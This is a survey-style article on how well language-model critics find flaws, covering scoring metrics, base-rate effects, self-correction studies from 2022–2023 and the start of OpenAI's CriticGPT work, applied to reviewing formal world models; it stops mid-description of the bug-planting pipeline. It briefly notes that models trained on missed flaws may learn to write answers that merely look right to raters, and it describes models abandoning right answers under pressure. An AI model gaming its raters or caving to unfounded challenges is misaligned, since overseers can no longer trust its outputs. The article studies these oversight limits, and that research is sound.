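# How well language-model critics find flaws in model outputs, 2022 to 2026, and what that predicts for AI review of formal world models

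## What a critic does and how its findings are scored

A critic is a language model that reads a piece of work, usually another model's output, and reports what is wrong with it. The work can be a program, a chain of reasoning, a list of references, or a mathematical description of some part of the world. Developers want critics because language models produce more code and text than people have time to check. Critics also interest AI safety researchers who hope to prove that an AI system will stay within safe limits. Such a proof has to start from a formal world model, a description of how the system's surroundings behave, written in a mathematical or programming language. An error in the description carries over into whatever follows from it. If language models write these descriptions, and the descriptions are long, other language models may have to do much of the checking.

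Whether that would work is partly an empirical question, and researchers have been counting the flaws critics catch and the ones they make up since 2022. These counts are easy to misread because the same critic can do very well on a benchmark and be nearly useless in practice, and because two research communities use the same phrase for opposite mistakes.

### The task

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the usual set-up. The critic reads a question and an answer, then writes a critique made up of comments, each attached to a passage it quotes from the answer. In one example, the question asks for a Python function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called /safedir. The answer checks whether the file's path starts with that name. The critic quotes this check and objects that a user could get round it with a similarly named directory,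 such as /safedir_old, or with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location.

Other critics return little more than a verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave models a specification and one module of Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and asked them to answer "correct" or "buggy" with a confidence and a short reason. Verdicts are much easier to score than free-form comments, but a verdict can be right for the wrong reason. Mahmud therefore had two models audit all 1,309 cases in which a reviewer had rightly called a module buggy. A third model broke ties, and a human checked every explanation the models labelled spurious. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of the cases. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest reviewer, labelled 74% of the buggy modules buggy but correctly explained the defect in only 41%. The lower figure is the relevant success rate for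 a reader who needs to know what the bug is, rather than only that there is one.

### The scoring terms

Suppose a critic goes through a batch of items and either flags or passes each one. To keep things simple, let every flawed item contain exactly one flaw. Four counts then describe everything that happened:

- C, the flawed items it flags (catches)
- M, the flawed items it passes (misses)
- A, the sound items it flags (false alarms, or hallucinated flaws)
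- S, the sound items it passes

The usual rates are all ratios of these counts and differ mainly in their denominators. The last two columns give the rates for one imaginary critic reading 1,000 outputs, first when 5% are flawed and then when half are.

| Measure | Share of what | Formula | 5% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | all items | (C + M) / (C + M + A + S) | 5% | 50% |
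| Recall | flawed items | C / (C + M) | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | sound items | A / (A + S) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | flagged items | C / (C + A) | 30% | 89% |
| Accepted-error rate | passed items | M / (M + S) | 1.2% | 18% |

In both columns, the critic catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. At the 5% base rate, 50 outputs are flawed and 950 are sound. The critic catches 40 of the flawed outputs and wrongly flags 95 sound ones, so about seven in ten of its 135 flags are false alarms. The 865 outputs it passes include 10 flawed ones. At the 50% base rate, it catches 400 of 500 flawed outputs and wrongly flags 50 sound ones, so about nine in ten flags are correct. But 100 of the 550 outputs it passes are flawed.

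Another category, the nitpick, is a reported flaw that is real but does not matter. Studies differ on whether nitpicks count for or against a critic. McAleese and colleagues, whose raters scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several attributes, treated both nitpicks and hallucinated bugs as drawbacks of long critiques. A stricter scorer could fairly count a nitpick towards precision, because the flaw is real.

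"False positive" means different things in two areas of research. In work on critics, a positive is a flaw, so a false positive is a false alarm. In work on training models with automatic checkers, a positive is an answer the checker accepts, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the checker missed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such checkers, uses the second meaning. It cites a model-based verifier that produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. That verifier accepted about a third of the wrong answers and rejected about a sixth of the right ones.

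The meaning of "recall" can reverse in the same way. Gupta and Joshi report an average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 for rule-based answer checkers, meaning the share of correct answers that the checkers accept. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of coding agents on scientific software, also counts passing the tests as the positive result, so a false positive is a patch that passes without fixing the problem. Mahmud avoids the ambiguity by using "false acceptance" and "false rejection"; "miss" and "false alarm" would also avoid it.

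Recall alone is a poor measure of a critic, because a critic can score 100% by flagging everything. *FinVerBench* (2026) tests whether models can spot errors in financial statements. In seven of the fourteen complete runs it reports under its original prompt, the model caught every error but also flagged every clean statement.

### Why the base rate changes the verdict

A little algebra separates what belongs to the critic from what belongs to the pile of work it reads:

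catches per false alarm = (recall / false-alarm rate) × (base rate / (1 − base rate))

The first factor, recall divided by the false-alarm rate, is a property of the critic. In the table it is 80% over 10%, or 8. The second factor is the prior odds that an item is flawed, which are 1 to 19 at a base rate of 5% and 1 to 1 at 50%. The imaginary critic therefore makes 0.42 catches per false alarm at the 5% base rate and 8 at 50%. If two critics review the same items, the second factor cancels, so the critic with the higher ratio of recall to false-alarm rate has the higher precision whatever the base rate.

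Benchmarks usually contain about as many flawed items as sound ones, or more, because a test with few flaws measures recall badly. In real use, the share of flawed items is often much smaller, which lowers a critic's precision. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this effect for citation verifiers, the tools that check whether a paper's references exist and are accurate. The benchmark holds 2,526 reference entries, with 14 kinds of fabrication and error, from invented identifiers to titles that are one word off. On the development split, the most precise independent verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 47.6% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the good ones. A little over half the entries in that split are bad, so its precision was about 92%. If only 2% of entries were bad, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions, precision would fall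 to 16.3%, and an organiser would investigate about five sound references for every bad one caught.

The other ranked systems had lower precision at that base rate. Claude Opus 4.7 caught far more of the bad entries (90.6%) but also flagged 15.4% of good ones, so its precision was 10.7%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1% and flagged 70.2% of good entries, for a precision of 2.6%, hardly better than picking references at random. A rule-based tool reached 24.8% but is left out of the ranking because the same team built it alongside the benchmark.

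These figures are all approximate. The 2% is an estimate, because the audits behind it count affected papers (53 of the 4,841 accepted at the NeurIPS conference in 2025) and nobody seems to have a firm rate per reference. The critics' scores also vary. Rewording the prompt shifted a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues queried Opus 4.7 in May and again in September, with the same prompt and settings, recall rose from 75.2% to 90.6% and the false-alarm rate from 7.2% to 15.4%. With the May figures, the formula gives Opus 4.7 a precision of about 17.6%, slightly ahead of Gemini. It is therefore rather uncertain which verifier comes first, but less uncertain that the leader's precision is somewhere near one in six.

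A critic with low precision can still be worth using. Kim and colleagues say the choice depends on the base rate of flaws, how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm, and how many flags human reviewers can check. False alarms matter most when a fabricated reference in print would be a minor embarrassment and reviewers are short of time. High recall justifies many wasted checks when a miss would be very harmful or when people will sort through the flags anyway.

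### Where the right answers come from

The rates described so far can be calculated only if someone knows which items are flawed. Studies of critics determine this in four main ways, each of which distorts the rates.

One way to know which flaws a text contains is to insert them. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) injected five errors into each of 30 artifacts and recorded where each error was and what the text should have said, so the denominator of recall is known exactly. Precision is less certain because the artifacts may have had defects of their own, and a correct report of one of those is scored as a false alarm. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which inserts security holes into code from GitHub, has to assume that the code had none to begin with, and lists this as a limitation.

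Planted flaws can be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the difference seems to depend on who plants them. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 circuit designs. Twelve reviewers missed 28 of 504 bugs that language models had produced, but only 9 of 504 that a program had made by changing a single operator. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easier to spot because it is one visible token, whereas a model's own bug sits inside code generated to look right. But the contractors who inserted bugs for McAleese and colleagues could check them against a critic, and their bugs were harder for humans to spot than naturally occurring ones. Recall on planted flaws may therefore be higher or lower than recall on natural ones.

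*Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, warns generally that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. Its expert judges could not reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones, and the imbalance between models' precision and recall in fixing bugs reappeared on a benchmark from another group. This evidence is fair but limited, because the second benchmark is itself partly synthetic, the check used 40 examples, and bugs that look natural to an expert might still be easier or harder for a model to find.

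A second source is flaws that people have already found. These flaws occurred naturally, but because a person has caught each one before, they tend to be the kind that people can catch. The lists are also incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) for which experts compiled lists of known issues several times. On each new pass, the experts found real issues that they had missed on the previous one, with no sign of convergence. Another 41 clusters of concerns, each raised by at least three review tools, were missing from the experts' list. Several of the researchers work for code-review companies.

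With a list like that, measured precision is too low, since true findings that are not on the list count as false alarms. Measured recall may well be too high, because critics are not penalized for missing flaws that nobody has found. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), a study of code review that builds its list from reference patches, does not report precision for this reason. This avoids a misleading figure, but readers cannot tell how many false alarms the reviewers raised.

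Failing tests look more objective, because a program that fails its test suite has something wrong with it and no expert has to say so. Tests are especially good at exposing omissions, which are hard to see because there is no faulty text to quote. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a patch meant to make a Python program accept only true or false. The patch checks whether the value is in the pair (True, False), which looks correct, but Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the program still accepts the number 1 and fails the official test.

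Tests can mislabel correct code as buggy and buggy code as correct. In Mahmud's first set of 120 pairs, six of the "buggy" modules turned out to be equivalent to the correct ones and failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Reviewers who passed these working circuits were scored as having missed a bug, and the six pairs accounted for half of all misses. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software issues. For 28.5% of those tasks, a persistent attacker found a patch that passed the tests despite being known to be wrong.

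A flag on code that passes its tests is therefore not necessarily a false alarm. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tried to measure how often such flags are correct by running the code on inputs that the hidden tests didn't cover. In two of 20 cases the code disagreed with the reference solution, in nine it agreed, and in the other nine the method produced no valid input. The confidence interval, from zero to 26.3%, is too wide to settle the question.

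When the work cannot be run, expert judgment is often the only way to score a critic's findings. Experts agree much more on some kinds of findings than on others. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), people voted on whether reported mismatches between a program and its documentation were genuine. On seven findings about matters such as record contents and lookup conditions, 34 of 35 votes were for "genuine". On ten findings about screens and navigation, the vote split 24 to 24, with two abstentions. A critic's precision on the second group is not meaningful, because there is no settled answer to check its findings against.

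Zhang and colleagues score review tools by what programmers do instead of by expert judgment. A review comment counts as useful if the programmer who opened the pull request acts on it, and counts against the tool if not. The method scales to hundreds of thousands of pull requests, but it cannot distinguish an invented bug from a correct comment that the programmer had no time to address. Experts who looked at 150 of the tools' comments without seeing how the programmers responded judged 60.7% to be real issues. The experts' assessments and the automatic scores ranked the eleven tools fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.69).

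### Why this matters for formal world models

A proof holds only of the model it is about. The point is easiest to see in a very small planning model, a list of the actions available in some situation together with what each requires and what it brings about. Here a person is in a room with one door:

```
unlock      requires: the door is locked
            result:   the door is unlocked

walk out    requires: the person is inside, the door is unlocked
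            result:   the person is outside
```

Suppose a formal model is used to prove that a person inside a room can always get out within two steps. The proof has two cases. If the door is unlocked, the person walks out. If it is locked, the person unlocks it and walks out. A proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows from the stated assumptions, will correctly accept this proof. But the model omits the requirement that a person must have the key to unlock the door, so the theorem is true in the model but doesn't guarantee that a person without the key can leave a real room.

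The model's rules do not contradict one another, and no test fails unless someone tries the handle. The flaw is an omission, like the one in the Python patch that let the number 1 through, so finding it means comparing the model with the door. A critic makes this comparison, treating "describe this door" as the question and the model as the answer.

The severity of a flaw depends on the claim being proved. If a model of a locked door omits the need for a key, it permits everything the real door permits and more. A proof that something can never happen in the model therefore also holds for the real door, but a proof that something can always be done does not carry over. If the model instead requires a key when the real lock can be forced open, "nobody without the key gets in" can be proved in the model but is false of the real door. A critic that sees the model but not the claim will have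 trouble telling a fatal flaw from a minor one.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), presents the best-known plan for using such proofs on AI. Its framework has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification or to bound the probability that it doesn't. The paper says the world model must be trustworthy and should cover every effect relevant to the specification, erring where feasible toward allowing too many possible effects. Engineers can write such models by hand for an aircraft controller. For messier settings, the paper suggests, among other options, that language models write them as probabilistic programs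 (programs in which some steps are random), perhaps with human experts auditing the full result. It also suggests that AI systems could critique proposed specifications. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down.

Writing down assumptions helps only if someone finds the wrong ones. A conference can tolerate one bad citation in a thousand, but a proof may depend on every rule in the model at once. In a model of 100 rules with a 5% base rate of flaws, five rules are wrong on average. The hypothetical critic from the table catches four of them, and people fix those four. If flaws and misses are independent, the chance that no wrong rule remains is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37%. Review raises that chance from 0.6%, but the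 model is still more likely than not to contain a flaw.

Dalrymple and colleagues use an expression of the same form for errors over time. If a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001 and n is 100, this lower bound is about 90%.

When AI reviews formal world models, misses matter more than false alarms, as long as people can keep up with checking the flags. Estimating how many flaws a critic will miss requires measuring both its recall on these models and the base rate of flaws in world models written by AI. The closest evidence comes from the few studies that have measured reviews of planning models.

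## 2022–2023: the first critique models and the failure of unaided self-correction

Early work on critics dealt with summaries of short texts, which are much simpler than a planning model and which a person can check in about ten minutes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to point out flaws in such summaries and measured whether this helped people find more of them. A year later, several groups asked models to criticise and correct their own answers without human help. The first results looked very good, but on reasoning problems most of the gains disappeared when other researchers stopped using the correct answers to guide the corrections.

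### Critics as assistants to people

OpenAI wanted critics to help the people whose ratings are used to train models. If a rater overlooks a flaw, training rewards the flawed answer, and the model may learn to write answers that look right to raters. Saunders and colleagues hoped a critic would help because confirming a reported flaw is usually easier than finding one.

Each task was to summarize one aspect of a passage. In one example, a player describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and the question is about the story's setting. The answer given is a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should mention that the setting is a video game.

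Paid labellers wrote summaries, judged whether summaries had flaws, wrote critiques, judged whether critiques were helpful, and revised summaries. The researchers then fine-tuned large language models to imitate these examples. The same model learned to write summaries and to criticise them, so the critic started with the same knowledge as the author.

In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt with a click. The assisted labellers listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. On summaries written by the model itself, labellers working alone found flaws 54% of the time, and assisted labellers 78%.

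A longer list of critiques is not necessarily better, since labellers might just be adopting bad ones. To test this, some labellers wrote summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and noted what the flaw was. Other labellers found it 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The writers of the summaries judged 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones. The model's help therefore raised recall on the planted flaws with almost no loss of precision, but even with that help, labellers missed more than half of them.

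These rates are for a person and a critic working together. The experiment gives no false-alarm rate for the critic alone, because the researchers made it criticise every summary, even a perfect one, and left people to judge which criticisms were valid.

Most of the model's critiques were about things the summary had left out. The missing key in the door model is the same kind of flaw, so the result is mildly encouraging for reviewing formal world models. But this critic could compare the summary with the whole passage, and most of the extra flaws people found were minor.

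Larger models more often wrote helpful critiques of their own flawed summaries, even though their summaries were harder to fault. Labellers found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries and in fewer than 70% of the strongest models'. The ability to criticise therefore grew faster than the difficulty of finding flaws. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was a general law.

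### What a model can tell is wrong and what it reports

A model might be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of picking the better of two answers from the same model.

- **Scoring.** The model scores each answer for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower score.
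- **Critiquing.** The model writes a critique of each answer, people judge whether each critique is valid and how serious it is, and the researchers keep the answer with the milder critique.

Scoring picked better summaries than critiquing did, so the scores must have contained information that the critiques left out. The gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. The same was true of a logic puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, where scoring also did better. Critiquing did better than scoring on addition and reading comprehension.

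The gap on summaries is especially striking because people throw out the invalid complaints, which gives critiquing an advantage in the comparison. But the gap doesn't prove that the model had spotted particular flaws and failed to report them. Saunders and colleagues point out that the scorer may have picked up the writing style of labellers whose summaries tended to be weaker. Still, the gap is a reason to ask a critic for a score as well as a list of flaws, so that a human reviewer can at least check the outputs that score badly but have no listed flaw.

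In the last experiment, models revised their summaries using their own critiques. Only large models produced better summaries this way. However, a large model did about as well, with a similar amount of computing, by writing eight new summaries and keeping the one it scored highest. Much of the work that followed in 2023 lacked a comparison like this.

### The self-correction loop

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model act as both author and critic, with no extra training. Their loop runs as follows:

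1. The model writes a first answer.
2. A new prompt asks the same model for feedback on that answer. The prompt contains examples of good feedback, which names a specific passage and proposes a specific change.
3. The loop stops if the feedback indicates that the answer is good enough, or after a maximum of four rounds.
4. Otherwise the model receives the question with all the earlier answers and feedback, writes a new answer, and returns to step 2.

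In one example, the model writes a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the function should use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the next version does.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks with three OpenAI models and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to the originals 74.6% of the time. The share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%.

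School mathematics was the exception. GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1% and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. It therefore questioned at most 6% of its answers, and even if all of those were wrong, its recall was below 25%.

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) proposed a similar method called RCI, for "recursively criticise and improve". RCI first prompts the model to find problems with its previous answer, then prompts it to improve the answer based on those problems. A set number of rounds, feedback from the environment, or a rule of thumb determines when the loop ends.

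*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a third model that writes a short note on what went wrong. The actor reads the one to three most recent notes before it tries again, and this repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. The method solved 91% of the short Python problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

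The weak point is the source of the evaluator's score. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one. On programming problems, the model wrote and ran up to six of its own tests, which is fairer because a programmer could do the same without knowing the solution.

Those home-made tests varied widely in quality. GPT-4's first attempts were wrong about 20% of the time on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of Python problems. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval but 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, so passing was weak evidence that an MBPP program worked. False alarms were also common. Among programs that failed the model's tests, 40% were actually right on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP. On MBPP, Reflexion scored three points below GPT-4 working alone.

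Shinn and colleagues also tested reflection without tests, on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. It solved 68% with reflection and tests, but only 52% with reflection and no tests. Each result differs from GPT-4 alone by only four problems, so this is weak evidence by itself. They argued that without tests the agent could not tell whether its program already worked, so it kept editing programs that did. Later, larger experiments found the same thing.

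### Taking away the answer key

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside information. Earlier experiments with two self-correction methods, RCI and Reflexion, had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so a model never had the chance to revise an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues reran both methods with and without this help.

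The experiments used GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and GPT-4 answered random samples of 200 questions from each of the first two. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions. All figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | First answer | Stopping when the answer is right | Two rounds with no answer key |
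|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rises when the model corrects itself with the answer key and falls when it does so without it. Some of the falls are small. GPT-3.5 answered about 16 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K questions correctly, and Huang and colleagues considered the HotpotQA set too small for detailed analysis. But GPT-4's wrong answers on GSM8K rose from 9 to 22 out of 200.

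Even the gains with the answer key are less impressive than they look. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 recovered about 57% of the questions it had first missed. Each question has five options, so random guessing among the remaining four, without repeats, would recover 50% in two tries.

A short calculation shows why the answer key matters so much. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *b* the share of right answers that revision spoils, and *r* the share of wrong answers that revision puts right. Accuracy after revision is then

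a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × r

With the answer key, *b* is zero, so accuracy cannot fall. Without it, revision helps only if

r / b > a / (1 − a)

GPT-3.5 was right on 75.9% of the GSM8K problems, so for revision to raise its accuracy, it had to fix wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. GPT-4 was right on 95.5%, so it had to fix wrong answers at more than 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. This is the base-rate effect again, since a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

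GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it turned a right answer wrong more often than it corrected a wrong one. It changed its answers much more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that dataset tend to look relevant to the question, so a prompt that casts doubt on the first choice pushes the model towards another.

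The prompt was part of the problem, since RCI's instruction to find problems implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo. When they told it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8K score went from 91.5% to 91.0% after two rounds, a difference of one question out of 200. A neutral prompt can remove most of the damage, at least for a stronger model, but no prompt they tried produced a gain. The score of Llama 2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds, depending on the wording.

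### Debate, and a better first prompt

Huang and colleagues found three faults in earlier evaluations, one of which was the use of correct answers. Another was comparing a method that uses many responses with a single response. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Debate beats a single answer, but so does self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer.

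On the full GSM8K test, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer. Debate among three copies of the model scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while a majority vote over the same number of separate answers scored 85.3% and 88.2%. Voting involves no criticism and works when right answers agree and wrong ones vary. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate also improves accuracy by bringing several answers into agreement.

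The remaining fault was a poor first prompt. One of Self-Refine's biggest gains came on a task that asks for text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not make clear that the model had to use all of them, and the feedback step then told it which were missing. When Huang and colleagues reran this with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0% to 61.1%. They then wrote a first prompt that asked for all the concepts, and the first answers used 81.8% of them, which self-correction lowered to 75.1%. The original gain came largely from feedback that supplied instructions missing from the first prompt.

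This objection applies to reasoning, where one wrong step can make the answer wrong while the text still reads well. It doesn't undo every result in *Self-Refine*. A preference for more engaging dialogue, for example, can't be marked right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues accept that models can sometimes improve the style or safety of their responses, because they are better at judging those qualities. The objection also doesn't undo the programming results in *Reflexion*, which relied on running tests. Formal world models seem much closer to reasoning than to style.

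### Giving way to a challenge

Models are easily led to replace right answers with wrong ones. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues asked ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged every answer, right or wrong. The challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that the user's teacher had called the answer wrong, contained no evidence. If the model's reply did not settle on an answer, the simulated user asked for a final one. The researchers called this the FlipFlop experiment and ran 67,640 conversations across seven tasks and five challenges.

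On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The drop depended heavily on the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell about 7 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and about 23 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" GPT-4 was among the steadier models, but its accuracy still fell about 6 points.

Every model changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so the changes carried some information, but not enough to break even. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 3. Because 88.4% of its first answers were right, the break-even condition above required a ratio of about 7.6, even if every changed wrong answer had become right.

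This is a problem for any system in which one model criticises and another rewrites. In the previous section's example of a 100-rule world model, the imaginary critic catches four of the five wrong rules but also flags nine or ten sound ones. If the writing model repairs all four but also acts on half of the false alarms and breaks those rules, the world model ends up with one old flaw and nearly five new ones, which is slightly worse than before the review. A person who could dismiss false alarms would prevent this, and a model that required evidence before changing anything might too.

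Laban and colleagues tried to reduce this tendency to give way when challenged by fine-tuning Mistral-7b, a small open model, on synthetic conversations. In half of them the right response was to give way, and in the other half it was to hold firm. The best version cut the average drop in accuracy from 9.5 to 3.8 points, but on the hardest tasks and challenges accuracy still fell by about 13 points. They also warn against a model that never changes its answer, since it would lose no accuracy in this test but would be useless to anyone with a valid correction.

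### Finding the mistake and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because a model doesn't notice its mistake or because it notices but can't fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor et al., 2023) tested finding and correcting mistakes separately.

The BIG-Bench Mistake dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. For four of the puzzles, at least three people marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. A mostly automatic check did the same for the fifth, which involves matching brackets. In one word-sorting solution, the model drops one of the four words, "hypochlorite", when it combines its partial results at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where such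 mistakes were, so the task was not ambiguous.

Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9% overall, when it judged one step at a time. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3%, and the other three scored below 25%. This measure is stricter than recall, because a model that correctly flags a solution as flawed but names the wrong step gets no credit.

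The models more often reported a mistake in solutions that had none when they judged each step separately, especially when they reasoned at length about each one. Tyen and colleagues suggest this is because every extra check is another chance to raise a false alarm. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one step in about 46% of flawless twelve-step solutions. A critic that checked a long formal model rule by rule would have the same problem.

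To test repair, the researchers told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The program kept the steps before the mistake, had the model rewrite the faulty step until it differed (up to eight tries), and then let it finish the solution. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the type of puzzle. Going back to a random step instead corrected only 5% to 22%. Between 0% and 11% of the answers that had been right became wrong, although most puzzle types had only 45 such answers.

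Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding the mistake is the main bottleneck. Other results from that year fit this, since models did better once something outside them judged their answers. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT accepted nearly all of its wrong mathematics answers as correct, and Madaan and colleagues report that gains in mathematics exceeded five points when the model could learn from an outside source that its answer was wrong. In *Reflexion*, where the evaluator for HotpotQA had the right answer, agents that reflected on their failures solved some questions they had missed, while agents that only tried again solved none of them.

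The evidence that models repair errors well is weaker than the evidence that they judge poorly, though. Even when given the exact location of the error, PaLM 2 failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers on every puzzle. The repair method also had the model retry only one step, which did not require it to understand a criticism. Part of the gain came from retrying, as the results for random steps show.

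Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which their loop failed on mathematics or on speeding up code. They blame the feedback for nearly all of the failures. It put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model carried out good advice badly. But suggesting an unsuitable fix is arguably a failure of repair, even though it happens in the feedback step. Poor judgment seems to explain why unaided revision lowers accuracy, since a model that could recognise its right answers would leave them alone. Weak repair seems to limit how much revision could improve accuracy.

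Tyen and colleagues tested how accurate a mistake-finder must be by simulating one that was right a given share of the time and otherwise pointed to the wrong place. For most of the puzzles, once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time, going back to the indicated step fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled. That threshold is too low for a model that is usually right already, because it has more right answers to spoil. On the object-swapping puzzle, with perfect information about the mistake, the method fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. It would raise accuracy from 50% to about 69%, but lower it from 99% to about 93%, and would break even at a starting accuracy of roughly 87%.

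They also trained a small model to find mistakes, each time training it on four of the puzzles and testing it on the fifth. It beat the much larger PaLM 2, which had only a few examples in its prompt, on four of the five puzzles. Its best score was 37.7%, well short of the threshold, but the result suggested that training could improve judgment even on kinds of problems the model had not trained on.

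All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current systems. Developers have since trained models to check and correct their own work using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching right answers, and this changed some of the results. The break-even condition still applies to newer models, and it gets stricter as they improve. A model whose first answers are right 99% of the time gains from unaided revision only if it fixes wrong answers at more than 99 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. It can avoid this condition by changing an answer only when outside evidence, such as a failed test, shows that the answer is wrong.

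## 2024: CriticGPT, bugs caught and bugs invented

Unaided self-correction failed on reasoning problems largely because models could not tell which of their answers were wrong. Researchers at OpenAI kept working on a different approach, in which a model criticises and a person decides what to do about the criticism. Saunders and colleagues had tried this on summaries in 2022, and in June 2024 McAleese and colleagues applied it to code. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review Python programs written by ChatGPT, and compared its reviews with those of contractors hired to do the same job. CriticGPT caught substantially more bugs than the contractors, but it also reported far more nitpicks and bugs that did not exist.

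OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes ChatGPT more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. CriticGPT was meant to help the people who rate the answers. OpenAI trained it the same way, using critiques instead of answers and adding one step at the beginning.

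### Planting the bugs

The raw material was a stream of questions and answers from ChatGPT's training data, restricted to answers in which at least half the lines were Python. From there the process ran as follows:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code so that it contains a subtle bug. McAleese and colleagues call this tampering.
2. The contractor writes a description of the bug, as if they had found it during a code review.
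3. An existing critic reviews the altered code three times. If it finds the bug every time, the contractor tries a trickier one.
4. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. They rate whether each critique reports the planted bug, whether it contains a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it is overall.
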